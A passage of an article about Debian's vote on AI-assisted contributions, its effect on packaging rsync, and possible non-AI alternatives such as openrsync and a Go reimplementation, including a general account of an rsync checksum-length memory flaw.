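Voters ranked the proposals, along with a ninth choice, "None of the above". Debian compares every pair of choices, and the winner is the one that most voters prefer to each of the others. The first column of figures below shows how many voters ranked each proposal above and below "None of the above". The last column shows how many ranked the winner, proposal 5, above and below each of its rivals.

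| Proposal | Main content | Against "None of the above" | Proposal 5 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI-assisted contributions in Debian's Social Contract | 144 to 257 | 287 to 115 |
| 2 | Allow them on conditions, including disclosure | 267 to 139 | 203 to 148 |
| 3 | Reject AI as far as practical | 176 to 230 | 272 to 127 |
| 4 | Accept them, marked as AI-assisted | 259 to 146 | 232 to 115 |
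| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI tools | 281 to 126 | (winner) |
| 6 | Encourage people to avoid AI, but leave the choice to them | 276 to 133 | 210 to 130 |
| 7 | Exclude AI output, but allow AI for research and criticism | 213 to 192 | 251 to 139 |
| 8 | Encourage people to avoid AI because of the climate | 225 to 176 | 244 to 154 |

The ban needed three votes in favor for every one against, because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its basic commitments. It did not get even a simple majority. But voters did not endorse AI either, since Proposals 6 and 8, which encourage contributors to avoid it, each had a majority over "None of the above". Proposal 6 came within five votes of the winner on that measure.

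Under the winning text, people who contribute to Debian must meet the same standards whatever tools they use. They should understand, review and test anything an AI has written, and they remain responsible for it. The text encourages but doesn't require them to disclose AI help. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a reviewer can still judge a contribution only by the changed lines. Proposal 2 would have asked contributors to disclose when AI had produced a significant part of their work, and suggested doing so with a line in the commit message much like Tridgell's.

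None of this applies to Tridgell's work on rsync. The resolution covers contributions to Debian, and rsync is *upstream*, Debian's word for the separate projects whose programs it packages. Even the strictest proposal, a ban, left out upstream projects and their security fixes, though its text allowed for adding upstream projects later. If it had passed, Debian developers would still have received Claude's commits in the next rsync update.

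The resolution does affect what Debian's own people do with rsync. If Henrique used an AI to adapt a patch, he would be responsible for the result. Developers also should not give an outside AI service embargoed security information, such as the patches Tridgell sent to distributors a week before 3.5.0, without explicit permission. Tridgell is not subject to such a rule, and he used Codex to audit the fixes for 3.4.3.

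Other packagers were already using AI on rsync. The changes in rsync 3.5.0 broke a patch that FreeBSD, a separate operating system, adds to preserve its special file flags. In *net/rsync*, rodrigo adapted most of the patch for 3.5.0, then had Claude review the work and write regression tests. He published a report of Claude's changes and later reversed its edits to the manual page. FreeBSD users could therefore get AI-assisted changes from their packager as well as from Tridgell.

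### Replacing rsync

People who want no AI-written code at all would first have to find out which of their programs, besides rsync, contain it. Sibaud compares their situation with an earlier split, in which opponents of systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, made their own version of Debian without it. The systemd opponents had only one program to replace, and alternatives already existed.

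Some critics proposed replacing only rsync with openrsync, which isn't in Debian's package collection. In a passage that Sibaud quotes, Tridgell said openrsync failed 85 of the 98 tests in the new test suite. The tests were written for rsync, and many check features that openrsync doesn't have. A program that lacks an option fails every test that uses it, and each of those failures counts as much as a corrupted file would. The itemize test requires the exact list of changes that rsync prints, so a program could copy every file correctly and still fail because it words the list differently.

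The figure measures how closely openrsync imitates rsync, and it is weak evidence of which program is more reliable. Rsync 3.4.3 passed all the old tests and still turned incremental backups into full ones. Compatibility does matter to someone with a ten-year-old script, but they would learn more by running the script on openrsync with a copy of their data, because the thirteen tests that openrsync passed may cover everything a simple script needs.

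Debian's interest in an alternative began before the dispute. In March 2025, in a discussion about packaging a Go version of rsync, Henrique thought it would be "handy to have an alternative packaged in the repository just in case", because he was worried about the state of rsync's maintenance. Russo (2025), in *Re: Bug#1101076*, was puzzled by this concern, because rsync had had three releases in twelve months and had always "just worked".

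Michael Stapelberg has written such a version, called gokrazy/rsync. In *How my minimal, memory-safe Go rsync steers clear of vulnerabilities*, Stapelberg (2026) compares it with the original on twelve flaws, six from January 2025 and six from May 2026. The most serious is of a kind that Go can prevent. The computer that sends the block checksums also specifies their length. rsync set aside 16 bytes for each checksum but, since a change in September 2022, could accept lengths of up to 64. An attacker could therefore write up to 48 bytes into neighbouring memory, which can be enough to take control of a server.

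Stapelberg's program was in one way worse, because it didn't check the length at all. But Go checks every access to a list of this kind as the program runs. When Stapelberg altered the sender to announce checksums of 512 bytes, Go stopped the server before it could write anything in the wrong place. He then added the missing check, so a bad length now causes an ordinary error and the server keeps running.

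Two of the flaws fixed in 3.4.3 also involve access to the wrong memory. One leaks a daemon's memory, and the other lets a hostile proxy overwrite a single byte. Go protects against such errors but not against a symlink race, in which the program opens a valid path that leads somewhere else. Stapelberg and Damien Neil discovered the symlink race in rsync (CVE-2026-29518). Stapelberg advises users of the Go version to upgrade to 0.3.3 or newer.

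Stapelberg calls the program "compatible, but minimal". He wrote it to serve software packages from his home router. At first it worked only as a server, but it can now send and receive as either a client or a server. Having fewer options leaves fewer places for security flaws, but it also means the program can't replace rsync everywhere. Anyone with an old backup script would have to check that the program supports every option the script uses, starting with --link-dest.

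One critic forked rsync 3.4.1, having heard that it was the last release without AI-written code, and announced the fork in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News. One reader replied, "Wow. You changed the README!" Another asked whether the critic planned to fix the open security issues. It isn't clear whether anyone has maintained the fork since.

Releases since 3.4.1 have fixed about 40 numbered flaws, most of which probably affect the fork. Tridgell's patches for 3.4.1 would save the fork's maintainer most of the work, but at least one of the patches Debian took from rsync in May lists Claude as a co-author. To keep AI-written code out, the maintainer would have to check each patch and rewrite the fixes by hand.
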